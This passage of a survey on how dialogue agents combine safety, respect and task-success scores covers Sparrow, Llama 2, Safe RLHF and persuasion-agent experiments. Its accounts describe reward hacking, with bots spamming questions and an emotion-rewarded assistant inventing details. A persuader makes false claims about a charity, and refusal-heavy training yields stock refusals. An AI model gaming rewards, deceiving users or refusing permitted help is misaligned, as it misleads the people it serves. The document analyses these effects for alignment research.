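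These results are good evidence for the whole training procedure, which also included new example answers, but weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores. The procedure was compared with refusal training, not with a weighted sum of the same scores, which might have done as well.

In a product, higher success can still compensate for lower safety, but not at a fixed rate as in a weighted sum. Doubling success makes up for halving safety, so the lower safety already is, the more success must rise to offset a further loss of the same size. A designer can change how much success is needed by raising safety to a power. With success × √safety, A scores 0.40, B 0.46, C 0.39 and D 0, so a product can select B, which no weighted sum could.

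Multiplying scores works only if they have a meaningful zero and no negative values. The standardised attributes in the acceptability score can be negative, so a dialogue with a standardised donation of −1 and a respect score of −2 would get +2, a high mark for a dialogue that is poor on both measures.

### Sparrow's two rules

DeepMind had combined objectives by multiplying scores three years before GPT-5, in Sparrow, an agent that answered factual questions with the help of web searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. They collected judgements about rules and quality separately. Some participants picked the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference model. Others tried to make the agent break a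 particular rule in conversation, then said whether it had, and their answers trained a rule model.

Raters agreed more when asked about specific rules than when asked about harm in general. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for a general instruction to avoid harmful statements. A single "respect" score may therefore be less consistent than separate scores for specific rules.

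When Sparrow answered a question, it generated eight candidate replies and chose the one with the highest value of

p × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p comes from the preference model and is 0.5 for a reply of average quality. Each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

The exponent 1/n turns the product of the rule scores into their geometric mean, which greatly weakens the penalty for breaking one rule among many. Suppose a reply is 99% certain to break one of 23 rules and certain to follow the other 22. Its rule factor is 0.01^(1/23) = 0.82. If the preference model rates it one point above average, p is 0.73 and the total is 0.60, which is higher than the 0.50 for a reply of average quality that is certain to follow every rule. Without the exponent, the first reply's total would be 0.007.

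Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning on the sum of the preference score and the mean of the rule scores, each rescaled to a comparable range. Sparrow therefore learned from one scoring formula and chose its final replies by another. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more but also made Sparrow break more rules. When training included the rule scores and hostile practice conversations, and Sparrow chose each reply from eight candidates, people got it to break a rule in 8% of attempts and still preferred its replies to those of the untrained versions.

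Results varied between rules, and the methods did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had too little data on these rules because they had limited how much of this material raters had to produce, to protect the raters' well-being. Insults and microaggressions are much of what a measure of respect should catch. The agent's bias also grew in some tests. On one set of ambiguous questions about social groups, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always following them. None of the 23 rules could have prevented this directly, since each is applied to a single dialogue.

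### Floors and switches

With a safety floor, the agent discards every reply whose safety is below a threshold and picks the most successful of the rest. If the floor is 0.5, it discards A and picks B, which has a success of 0.6. High success can't make up for safety below the floor, and extra safety above the floor can't make up for lower success, so C gets no credit for being much safer than B.

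A minimum standard is attractive for respect because a designer can state what is unacceptable without putting a dollar value on an insult, and an agent that meets the standard can then concentrate on its job. The rule also needs an instruction for when every candidate reply fails, usually to refuse.

Meta's chat models of 2023 used a related rule. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate models for safety and helpfulness, partly because the two goals conflict and might confuse a single model. A switch then decided which score became the reward:

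- If the prompt carried a tag for possibly risky topics, or the reply's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On an untagged prompt, all four replies in the example exceed the 0.15 threshold, so the most helpful one, A, wins. On a tagged prompt, only safety counts, so D wins as the safest. If the threshold is 0.5 and the prompt is untagged, A, B, C and D score 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and B wins, as it does under a floor.

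But the switch can rank a reply that fails the safety threshold above one that passes, which a real floor would never do. A, the guilt trip, fails the 0.5 threshold and gets its safety score of 0.2, while D, the polite goodbye, passes and gets its helpfulness score of 0, so A ranks higher.

How well any threshold works also depends on the indicator's accuracy. In Meta's safety test, a cut-off of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. For every 100 unsafe replies, it caught 55, missed 45, and wrongly flagged about 7 safe ones. *Llama 2* reports these figures to justify the threshold, but the missed replies would get the helpfulness score as their reward unless the tag caught them. A higher threshold would miss fewer unsafe replies but flag more safe ones. With a guard model that raises as many false alarms as PolyGuard, a floor could block much ordinary conversation.

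Errors near the threshold have an especially large effect. If the indicator gives B a safety score of 0.45 instead of 0.6, B is disqualified instead of winning. In a weighted sum with a safety weight of 0.3, the same error would lower B's score by only 0.045.

Some systems still use separate models for helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and a safety model built on the 8-billion-parameter version. Using the smaller model for safety would be risky in any system that requires a minimum safety score.

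Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, provide some direct evidence on floors, though mainly as a baseline for their own method. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and used LlamaGuard, a guard model, to sort them into safe and unsafe. They took the safe reply with the highest reward score as the good example and the unsafe reply with the lowest as the bad one, then trained a version of Llama 3 on these pairs.

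| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness alone | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Safety alone | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Floor, one objective after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Floor, both objectives together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training on both objectives together with the floor made the model almost always harmless and slightly more helpful than before. The model was also safer and more helpful than one trained on safety alone, but less helpful than one trained on helpfulness alone, which won 68.3% of its comparisons. Training on one objective after the other kept the safety gain but lost the helpfulness, so the order of training matters as well as the rule.

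### Limits on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) first sought the most helpful model whose replies to every prompt were all harmless, a requirement close to a safety floor. Crowdworkers checked replies against 14 categories of harm and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and harm labels. The cost is positive for a harmful reply and negative for a harmless one, so the original requirement was that no reply should have a cost above 0.

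They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, because a model can produce an enormous number of different replies. So they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise average helpfulness, provided that average cost + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. To train on this, they used a standard technique that turns the limit into a penalty:

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost + d)

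The multiplier λ works like a weight on safety, but it adjusts itself. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, prints the update:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit)

Suppose λ is 1 and the step size α is 0.1. If the average cost is 0.5 over the limit, λ rises to about 1.05, and the next round of training gives more weight to reducing harm. If the average cost is 0.5 under the limit, λ falls to about 0.95, and the next round gives more weight to helpfulness.

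A fixed weight strong enough for a model that often says harmful things may be too strong once the model has improved. A self-adjusting multiplier solves this problem by changing the weight during training. Designers will also usually find it easier to set a limit on harm than to decide how much harm a given gain in helpfulness is worth. Dai and colleagues report that three rounds of this training made a small model, Alpaca-7B, both more helpful and less harmful, and that the self-adjusting multiplier balanced the two better than fixed weights did.

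In the four-reply example, though, an average limit lets the agent give a reply below the limit in most conversations. Suppose the agent meets the same situation many times and its average safety must be at least 0.5. The most successful way to comply is to use A in 60% of conversations and C in 40%. The average safety is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50, and the average success is 0.70. B would satisfy the limit every time, but its success is only 0.6, so the agent never uses it. The multiplier settles at 0.67, the weight at which A and C tie in the sum. The original limit, applied to every reply at the same level, would have selected B.

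A low average can also hide a rare disaster. If 99 replies have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below the limit of 0 even if that one reply explained how to poison a water supply. A limit on the average suits minor harms that add up, such as slightly brusque replies, but it is a poor safeguard against anything that should never happen even once.

Later researchers know about this weakness. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the average version a relaxation of a limit on each reply, and says that many studies use it because it makes training feasible. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model is producing a reply. It also describes several alternatives to the average limit. HC-RLHF (2025) uses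 a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) limits the whole distribution of harm instead of the mean, which seems the more direct answer to rare disasters. The simple average is still in use, however, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Dai and colleagues' constraint for its experiments, along with reward and cost models from the same project.

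Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the multiplier. They argue that it makes training unstable and guarantees safety only on average over the course of training. They replace it with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

average helpfulness − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

A model within the limit receives no penalty, and one that exceeds it receives a penalty of λ times the excess. The paper proves that if λ is large enough, the best model under this formula exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount. If the greatest possible reward is 1 and the permitted excess is 0.01, λ has to be at least 100. The paper's experiments use a moderate value, so the proof doesn't cover the trained models.

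Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit still applies to the average, so the name overstates what the formula does. In the example, any λ above 0.67 gives the same mixture as before, with A in 60% of conversations. Pandit and colleagues reject a limit on each reply because training would be brittle if it had to focus on the single worst reply.

A compromise would be to calculate the penalty for each reply separately and then average the penalties. With a threshold of 0.5, A falls short by 0.3 and loses 0.3λ, while B loses nothing, so B wins whenever λ is above 1. Safe replies could no longer offset unsafe ones, and training wouldn't have to depend on the worst case.

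Human evaluators preferred the new method's replies in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the researchers had changed the cost model as well as the penalty, and the new cost model may explain much of the improvement. They show that the Safe RLHF cost model was sensitive to alarming words. It gave a score of 0.70, on the unsafe side, to a reply that told a user not to attempt social engineering because it is "dangerous and unethical". The new cost model gave the same reply 0.35 and classed it as safe. Training on the old scores would have penalised the model for refusing.

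Training a cost model on comparisons is part of the problem. A comparison of two harmless replies must still rank one as more harmful. Five replies give ten such comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can push a harmless reply's score into the unsafe range. Pandit and colleagues train on the labels alone. Any rule with a threshold would have the same problem, because a threshold needs a score whose absolute value is meaningful, whereas a weighted sum can work with a score that only ranks replies sensibly.

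### Safety before everything else

Strict priority compares replies on safety first and uses success only to break ties. In the example, D wins because its safety score of 1 is higher than 0.95. Under this rule, a donation can never make up for any amount of harm, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight or a threshold.

The standard objection is that the safest thing to say is usually nothing. Glaese and colleagues point out that an agent that always answers "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful. Huang and colleagues found that training on safety alone cut the rate of helpfulness wins from 50% to 35.9%, and they note that models often learn uninformative stock refusals when training concentrates on safety. The Llama 2 switch amounts to an even stricter rule on tagged prompts, where helpfulness doesn't break ties.

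Refusing also looks safer than it is, because an indicator based only on the reply doesn't account for the harm of withholding help. D would get the same perfect score if the user had asked whether two medicines were dangerous together, and under strict priority that score would decide the outcome.

The rule's strictness depends on how many decimal places the safety indicator reports. With three decimals, ties almost never occur, so success has almost no influence and a meaningless difference between 0.998 and 0.997 can determine the outcome. If the indicator only reports "safe" or "unsafe", and B, C and D are all safe, the three tie and B wins on success. Strict priority with a yes-or-no indicator therefore sets a minimum safety requirement. This is probably the most defensible way to use strict priority, for a short list of things that no amount of success could justify.

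### When a better reply is available

All these rules choose among the replies a model can produce, and Huang and colleagues argue that those replies are the main limitation. When they gave a model prompts from a safety dataset, over 30% of its replies got the lowest helpfulness grade, and generating 64 replies instead of 16 did not help. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, almost every safe reply is unhelpful. So they rewrote such prompts to include a legitimate request as well, so that a single reply could be both safe and helpful. When they trained on both objectives together, the rewritten prompts raised the average overall reward by 4.6%.

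Adding a fifth reply to the example shows the benefit. Suppose E is "Please don't give what you need yourself. Would you pass our appeal on to a friend?", with a success of 0.7 and a safety of 0.9. E ranks first under the product, with 0.63, and under the floor of 0.5. It even ranks first, narrowly, under the weighted sum with a safety weight of 0.3, where it scores 0.97 and A scores 0.96.

Strict priority still selects D. The limit on average safety still allows A, with its remarks about starving children, and the most successful mixture uses A in 57% of conversations and E in the other 43%. E is so safe that the agent can use A this often and still meet the limit.

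## How a combined score changes what the agent says

A designer can use a score to change what an agent says in two main ways. In selection, the language model stays the same and writes several candidate replies, and the agent sends the one with the best score. In training, the score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model until it writes high-scoring replies without needing selection.

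Selection is easier to control, because the agent can only send replies that the unchanged model would have written, but it adds time to every turn. Training takes time only once and keeps later replies quick, but it can lead a model to write sentences that nobody has seen or checked.

### Looking a few utterances ahead

Sanders and colleagues used selection. Their progression function, which estimates the final score during a conversation, is weak at judging a single utterance, so they let the agent simulate some of the conversation that might follow. They took this technique, called rollouts, from a negotiating agent that Lewis and others built in 2017. That agent simulated the rest of the bargaining and added up the value of the items it would win. A charity conversation has nothing to add up until the end, so their agent uses the progression function's estimate instead.

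Each time the persuader has to speak, the program goes through five steps:

1. The language model writes several candidate replies.
2. For each candidate, the same model writes several continuations of the conversation, speaking for both sides.
3. The progression function estimates the acceptability score from the end of each continuation.
4. The program averages the estimates for each candidate.
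5. The agent sends the candidate with the highest average and throws the rest away.

Here is an invented example with two candidates and three continuations of each.

| Candidate | Estimates for the three continuations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you give a dollar today?" | 1.4, 1.0, −0.9 | 0.5 |
| "What do you think of the charity so far?" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 |

The agent asks for the dollar, although one of the three simulated persuadees reacted badly. Averaging over continuations is another form of compensation, since two good outcomes make up for a bad one. A designer who cared more about not upsetting anyone could rank candidates by their worst continuation instead, and the agent would then ask the question about the charity.

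### The self-play test

To test this, Sanders and colleagues took a version of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions, and trained it further on Persuasion For Good, with markers indicating which role to play. They removed 41 of their 174 test dialogues because the persuadee had pledged a donation within the first ten utterances. For each of the remaining 133, the model read the first ten utterances, which people had written, and generated ten more, playing both the persuader and the persuadee. It used rollouts only for the persuader's utterances.

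The experiment compared three settings: no rollouts, a small setting (two candidates, two continuations of each, three utterances per continuation) and a large setting (three candidates, three continuations of each, five utterances per continuation). Running each setting five times with different random seeds produced 1,995 dialogues and took about four days on two graphics processors.

| | No rollouts | Small setting | Large setting |
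|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated utterances per reply | 0 | 12 | 45 |
| Estimated acceptability | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Persuader's sentiment | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Persuadees who pledged | 38% | 45% | 47% |

Every improvement over the setting without rollouts was statistically significant, and the persuadee's sentiment also rose. The share of conversations with a pledge increased from 38% to 47%, or about 12 more pledges in 133 conversations. Most of that gain came from the small rollout setting. The large one used almost four times as much simulation to add another two percentage points.

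The rise in estimated acceptability is weak evidence, because the same model chose the replies and graded the finished dialogues. Sanders and colleagues say they expected this rise. The sentiment figure is only a little more independent. The same classifier measured the persuader's sentiment and supplied the sentiment values for the training data, so if it overrates exclamation marks, for example, an agent that used more of them would appear to have become more courteous.

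Pledges are the best of the three measures because a separate classifier detected them. But DialoGPT generated the pledges, and no real money was at stake. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that people may not respond as DialoGPT does and call for tests with human users.

The test also doesn't show that the sentiment terms had any effect. In the training data, positive sentiment goes with larger donations, so an agent that planned for donations alone might have become just as cheerful. Checking this would have required training another progression function on donations only and repeating the same 133 conversations with it, which the experiment didn't do. The experiment also had no indicator of hate speech, bias or politeness, either in the score or in the measurements afterwards. The claim that sentiment in the score encourages the agent to be courteous, polite and respectful is plausible,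 but this experiment didn't test it.

### Three pairs of conversations

Sanders and colleagues print three of the openings with two endings each, one without rollouts and one with them. In the first pair's version without rollouts, the persuadee says "I'm broke right now", and the persuader answers that it's okay. They designed the acceptability score for cases close to this one. The progression function scored the conversation −2.65, near the bottom of its usual range. The persuadee's sentiment was roughly neutral rather than warm, which may explain part of the low score, and the estimate may also be wrong. Still, an agent that plans with this estimate has a strong reason to avoid conversations in which people admit to being short of money.

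With rollouts, the same opening leads to a persuadee who offers to "donate half", and the estimate is 0.15.

In the second pair, the persuader with rollouts falsely tells the persuadee that Save the Children is "not an international non-governmental organization". When the persuadee asks about the charity's ratings, the persuader admits to having no idea and then calls the charity very trustworthy. The persuadee promises to donate after doing some research. The estimate is 0.36, compared with −0.43 for the version without rollouts. The score does not measure whether the persuader's statements are true.

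In the third pair, the persuader with rollouts asks outright for $2, the most that anyone could give, and gets it.

The persuadee's sentiment was higher with rollouts in all three pairs, while the persuader's was lower in two of them. Three examples are too few to outweigh an average over 1,995 dialogues, but they are consistent with how the method works. It searches for replies that are followed by an agreeable persuadee and a pledge, and making the persuader kinder is only one way to get those outcomes.

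### Why a penalty can disappear before the agent uses it

The indicators in this design affect only the training labels, which are the acceptability scores that the progression function learns to predict. During a conversation, the agent runs only the progression function, not the sentiment classifier or any hate-speech classifier the designer might have added.

Penalizing a behavior that never appears in the training dialogues does not change what the agent says. This follows from the design, although Sanders and colleagues did not test it. Suppose a designer adds a hate-speech indicator and, distrusting the covariance weight, sets the penalty by hand at 5 points, or even 5,000. If none of the 577 training dialogues contains hate speech, no dialogue loses any points. The labels stay the same, so training produces the same progression function, and the agent picks the same replies it would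 have picked without the penalty.

The progression function might still, by luck, give a hateful reply a low estimate because the text resembles angry conversations that raised nothing. If a dozen training dialogues did contain hate speech, the model would have to learn the penalty from those examples alone, and with an average error of 0.95 it could easily get it wrong.

A simple remedy is for the agent to run the hate-speech classifier on every candidate reply before sending one, and discard those that fail. Three candidates require three extra classifications, which take very little computation compared with simulating 45 utterances. The agent can also check its own lines in the simulated continuations, to catch a harmless reply that tends to lead to an insult two turns later. This filtering needs no hateful dialogues with known donations, and it keeps safety as a minimum requirement instead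 of folding it into a predicted total. However, it still lets through any hate speech the classifier fails to recognise.

### Selecting replies by the user's reaction

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) selected replies both with and without a sentiment requirement, a comparison the self-play test lacks. They used conversations between BlenderBot and members of the public from August 2022 to January 2023, with 3.1 million messages from each side. They judged the bot's messages by what the user did next, without asking anyone to rate them. One rule counted a message as good if the user replied at all. Others required a reply of at least 5 words, at least 20 words, or at least 5 words that was also positive or joyful.

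For each rule, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a message would count as good. The new agent then generated 20 candidates at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. Crowdworkers compared 200 replies, or 100 for the less promising versions, with those of the ordinary BlenderBot, and GPT-3.5 checked 200 replies of each version for undesirable properties. (On these questions, it had agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.)

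| A good message is one after which the user... | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Preferred to ordinary BlenderBot | Ordinary BlenderBot preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot, no such rule) | 17.0% | 9.0% | | |
| replies at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| writes at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | 43.0% | 31.0% |
| writes at least 5 words | 19.0% | 9.5% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
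| writes at least 5 words, positive | 9.5% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| writes at least 5 words, joyful | 8.5% | 6.0% | 36.5% | 27.0% |

Adding positive sentiment to the five-word rule cut the share of controversial replies from 19% to 9.5%. With 200 replies in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This result is the best evidence in this line of work that a sentiment term can improve what an agent says.

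Selecting for any reply raised the controversial share to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the agent was provoking people into replying again. Their guess is reasonable, but the rise is only borderline significant for samples of this size, and the increase in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% could well be due to chance.

The form of the successful rule probably matters too. A message counts as good only if the user's answer is both long enough and positive, so an angry 200-word reply fails, and so does a happy "Thanks!" Length can't make up for anger under this rule, as it could in a weighted sum.

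The 20-word rule had the largest lead with crowdworkers, 43% to 31%, but it also tied for the highest rate of unfriendly replies, so approval was a poor guide to unfriendliness. When replies were selected for joy, 22.5% were insincere, compared with 20% for the ordinary bot, and the share that asked off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues also warn that a bot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice. They did not measure this, but it could easily happen, since few people respond joyfully to a question about an eviction.

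### Training a chatbot against toxicity

The early training experiments used much weaker models and are now mainly of historical interest, but they set out the method clearly. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning to make a general chatbot less toxic. They started with a chatbot trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations and had it talk to a fixed copy of itself for three turns each. They kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to deteriorate.

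A classifier trained on 160,000 labelled online comments estimated the probability that each reply was toxic, and the bot received this probability as a negative reward. Other versions earned a reward for positive sentiment, asking questions, not repeating themselves, or staying close in meaning to the other speaker's words.

To check the result, Saleh and colleagues had the bots answer 10,000 messages and counted swear words. The original bot swore in 1.5% of its replies. Training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two thirds.

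The check is more independent than grading the bot with its own reward, but it measures much the same thing, because a toxicity classifier of this kind relies heavily on individual words. Saleh and colleagues found that the bots learned the toxicity and sentiment rewards equally well whether training adjusted single words or whole utterances, which they attribute to the close link between these rewards and word choice. In one exchange printed in the paper, the bot trained against toxicity answers "you're so stupid" with "you're cute". That reply would probably pass a toxicity test, but it isn't a respectful way to deal with an angry user.

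Under word-by-word training, the bot rewarded for asking questions learned to repeat a single question, and it got the lowest ratings of all the bots trained on one reward. Saleh and colleagues therefore trained further bots on all five rewards together, reasoning that several partly conflicting rewards would be harder to exploit than one. Crowdworkers talked to these bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity and how well their replies fitted what the user had written.

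| Bot | Quality | Sum of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewards | 2.84 | 14.27 |
| Trained word by word | 2.89 | 13.84 |
| Trained on words and whole utterances | 2.91 | 14.49 |

The differences are tiny, and a quality score of 2.9 out of 7 is poor. On a more favourable reading, training for positive and less toxic language need not make a conversation worse, which matters to a designer who wants safer language for its own sake.

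### When users smile more and approve less

Jaques and colleagues trained their bots on recorded conversations with people, rather than simulated ones, using eight rewards that they weighted by hand. One rewarded the user's laughter, which they detected from strings such as "haha" and "lol". They also describe a toxicity reward but left it out of the final combination.

A bot trained only to maximise such rewards soon stopped making sense. To earn the reward for questions, it produced endless strings of them, such as "where did you say to me?" So they made the bot pay for departing from ordinary language. For each word, the bot maximised

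reward / 2 + ln p − ln π

Here p is the probability that the original language model gives the word, and π is the probability that the trained bot gives it. Suppose the original model gives a word a probability of 0.1% and the bot raises this to 10%. The penalty is ln(0.1 / 0.001) = 4.6, so the word has to add 9.2 points of reward to offset it. The penalty keeps the bot's language close to normal, but it does not discourage offensive language that the original model already used often, because there is no penalty for leaving a word's probability unchanged.

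Eighty crowdworkers then talked to the bots and rated them. The ratings below are on a scale of 1 to 7, and the sum adds up five of them. The last column combines signs of enjoyment in users' messages, such as positive sentiment and laughter, and is measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Bot | Quality | Diversity | Sum of five ratings | Users' enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewards | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
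| Rewards without the anchor | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Rewards with the anchor, standard method | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Rewards with the anchor, alternative method | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The anchored bots drew more positive language and laughter from users than the original bot did, as intended, but users rated them clearly lower. Sentiment scores alone would have suggested that the conversations had improved. Jaques and colleagues attributed much of the difference in ratings to repetition, because the bots had settled on a narrow range of cheerful remarks that were well received in the training data.

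It also mattered whose sentiment earned the reward. Jaques and colleagues trained eight more bots, each on a single reward. The bot rewarded for its own positive sentiment got the lowest quality rating, 1.90, and the one rewarded for the user's got the highest, 2.60. With 40 ratings per bot, the margins of error overlap slightly, so the ranking is tentative. But it suggests that a designer who wants sentiment in a score should give more weight to the user's tone than to the agent's, since an agent can sound cheerful however it treats the user.

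One result supports the hope that rewarding sentiment also makes bots more polite. The researchers noticed that bots trained on the combined rewards had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, although no reward measured politeness. To track the change, they drew up lists of phrases such as "may I" and "no worries", which are evidence of politeness but not of respect.

### Politeness as a setting

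A designer can also control politeness by giving the model the desired level as an input, instead of using a score to choose or reward replies. Wang, Papangelis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Can You be More Social?*, using text messages between a ride-sharing company's support staff and new drivers who still had to submit documents and pass checks. During training, the model received a driver's message together with the politeness and positivity scores of the real reply, and learned to produce that reply. After training, a user could raise or lower either score.

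The researchers raised each setting, politeness and positivity, by one standard deviation and compared the new replies with the originals. Automatic classifiers gave the new replies higher average scores, up from 0.60 to 0.74 for politeness and from 0.15 to 0.26 for positivity. Crowdworkers then compared 200 pairs of replies for each setting. They judged the reply with added politeness more polite in 44% of pairs and the original more polite in 13%. For positivity, they chose the new reply in 28% of pairs and the original in 35%, a difference that chance could explain.

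Wang, Papangelis and colleagues suspect that their sentiment tool measures something other than an upbeat manner, and they also list the small sample and unclear instructions to the crowdworkers as possible causes. Whatever the cause, a combined score could have the same problem. An agent selected or trained on the tool's scores would have appeared to improve a great deal.

Their analysis of messages from human staff also suggests a problem with covariance weights, whose sign could depend on the outcome the company chooses. In a regression that accounted for the driver's age, city and earlier messages, a message that was one standard deviation more polite was about 4 percentage points more likely to get a reply within a day, while one that was one standard deviation more positive was about 5 points less likely. Both attributes had a slight positive link, of about 0.1 percentage points, with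 the driver completing a first trip within a week. If these links carried over to the covariances, a score built around replies would penalise a positive tone and a score built around first trips would reward it very slightly, even though both used the same messages and the same indicator.

### Rewarding the user's emotions

More recently, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the training route to larger language models in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Their assistant searches a database and makes bookings. At each turn it identifies the user's emotion, works out what the user wants, queries the database, decides what to do, and picks one of five manners for its reply: neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative. They trained it first on 8,438 human dialogues labelled with emotions, then through practice with a simulated user.

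The emotion reward compares several replies at the same point in a conversation. The simulated user reacts to each one, and the program scores the reaction as 1 if the emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. It then standardises the scores within the group. If four replies get 1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four get −1, the program discards the group, so the model learns nothing from situations where every reply it tried made the user unhappy.

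A separate reward measures whether the whole dialogue achieves the user's goal, and the combined reward is a weighted sum of the two. Feng and colleagues tried the rewards separately and together on two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and evaluated each version on 3,000 simulated dialogues.

| Training | Llama: success | Llama: user sentiment | Phi: success | Phi: user sentiment |
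|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues, no emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 47.2% | 0.299 |
| Human dialogues with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| ... plus emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| ... plus success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| ... plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With the emotion reward alone, the Llama version made simulated users happiest but completed fewer of their tasks and left out or invented more details. Feng and colleagues explain that a reply can please the simulated user even if its information is incomplete or made up. Adding the success reward fixed this, and the version trained on both rewards had the highest success rate.

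This result favors combining goals, but it didn't carry over fully to Phi. With that model, user sentiment was slightly lower when the emotion reward was added to the success reward than with the success reward alone. Feng and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on the model and that the rewards need more careful weighting.

The researchers also tested an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, which works from written instructions without further training. Telling it to consider the user's emotions barely changed simulated users' sentiment, which went from 0.229 to 0.230. They think this is probably because the assistant gave long, exhaustive answers in few turns, which left it little room to adapt.

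Real people also talked to the trained assistant. According to Feng and colleagues, the main differences appeared in how it recovered from misunderstandings, asked for clarification and ended conversations. Courtesy is useful in those situations. But the emotion reward depends only on how the user feels, so an assistant that flatters users, or agrees with their insults about other people, earns the reward if they enjoy it.

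Some persuasion research leaves politeness out of the score. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) measures success only by the persuadee's judged intention to donate, so a persuader who pesters someone until they agree scores as well as one who asks once and gets a willing yes. Such an agent may still be polite, because developers usually train language models on human preferences, which tends to make them polite whatever the task, but the score does not penalize it for being rude.

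## How raising a combined score can lower one of its parts

Training on a weighted sum of attributes can raise the total while lowering one of them. If the weights are equal and an agent gains two points of success but loses one point of respect, its total rises by one point. This decline in one objective as another improves is called interference. Lu and Jiang, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for predicting when it will happen and test the rule on language models.

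### The covariance law

Suppose an agent writes many replies to the same message, and each reply has a combined score and a value for respect. If the higher-scoring replies tend to be the more respectful ones, a small training step makes the agent more respectful. If they tend to be the less respectful ones, the same step makes it less respectful. As a formula:

change in an attribute ≈ η × Cov(attribute, combined score)

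Here η (eta) is the size of the training step. The covariance is computed over the agent's own replies to one message, then averaged over all the messages in training. A different covariance, computed from recorded conversations between people, sets the weights of the acceptability score. The covariance in the law changes during training because the agent's replies change.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with an agent that has only two possible replies. In this invented version, a persuadee has just said that money is tight.

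| Reply | Respect | Combined score | Probability at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Pushy | 0 | 0.9 | 20% |

The training step multiplies each reply's probability by exp(η × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. With η = 1, each step multiplies the odds of the pushy reply by exp(0.9 − 0.6) = 1.35.

| Training steps | Pushy replies | Average respect |
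|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.01 |

For two replies, the covariance is the product of their two probabilities, the gap in respect and the gap in score. At the start it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.048, so the law predicts that average respect will fall by about 0.048 in the first step. It actually falls by 0.052, because the law is exact only for very small steps.

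The product of the probabilities is close to zero when one of the replies is rare, so a rare fault grows slowly at first. If the pushy reply starts with a probability of 0.1%, it reaches only 2% after ten steps but 29% after twenty. A designer who checked only the first few steps would miss this growth. If the agent never writes the pushy reply, the covariance is zero and training does not change the attribute.

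### Politer and pushier at the same time

When the combined score is a weighted sum, its covariance with an attribute splits into one part for each term:

Cov(attribute, score) = w₁ · Cov(attribute, attribute₁) + w₂ · Cov(attribute, attribute₂) + …

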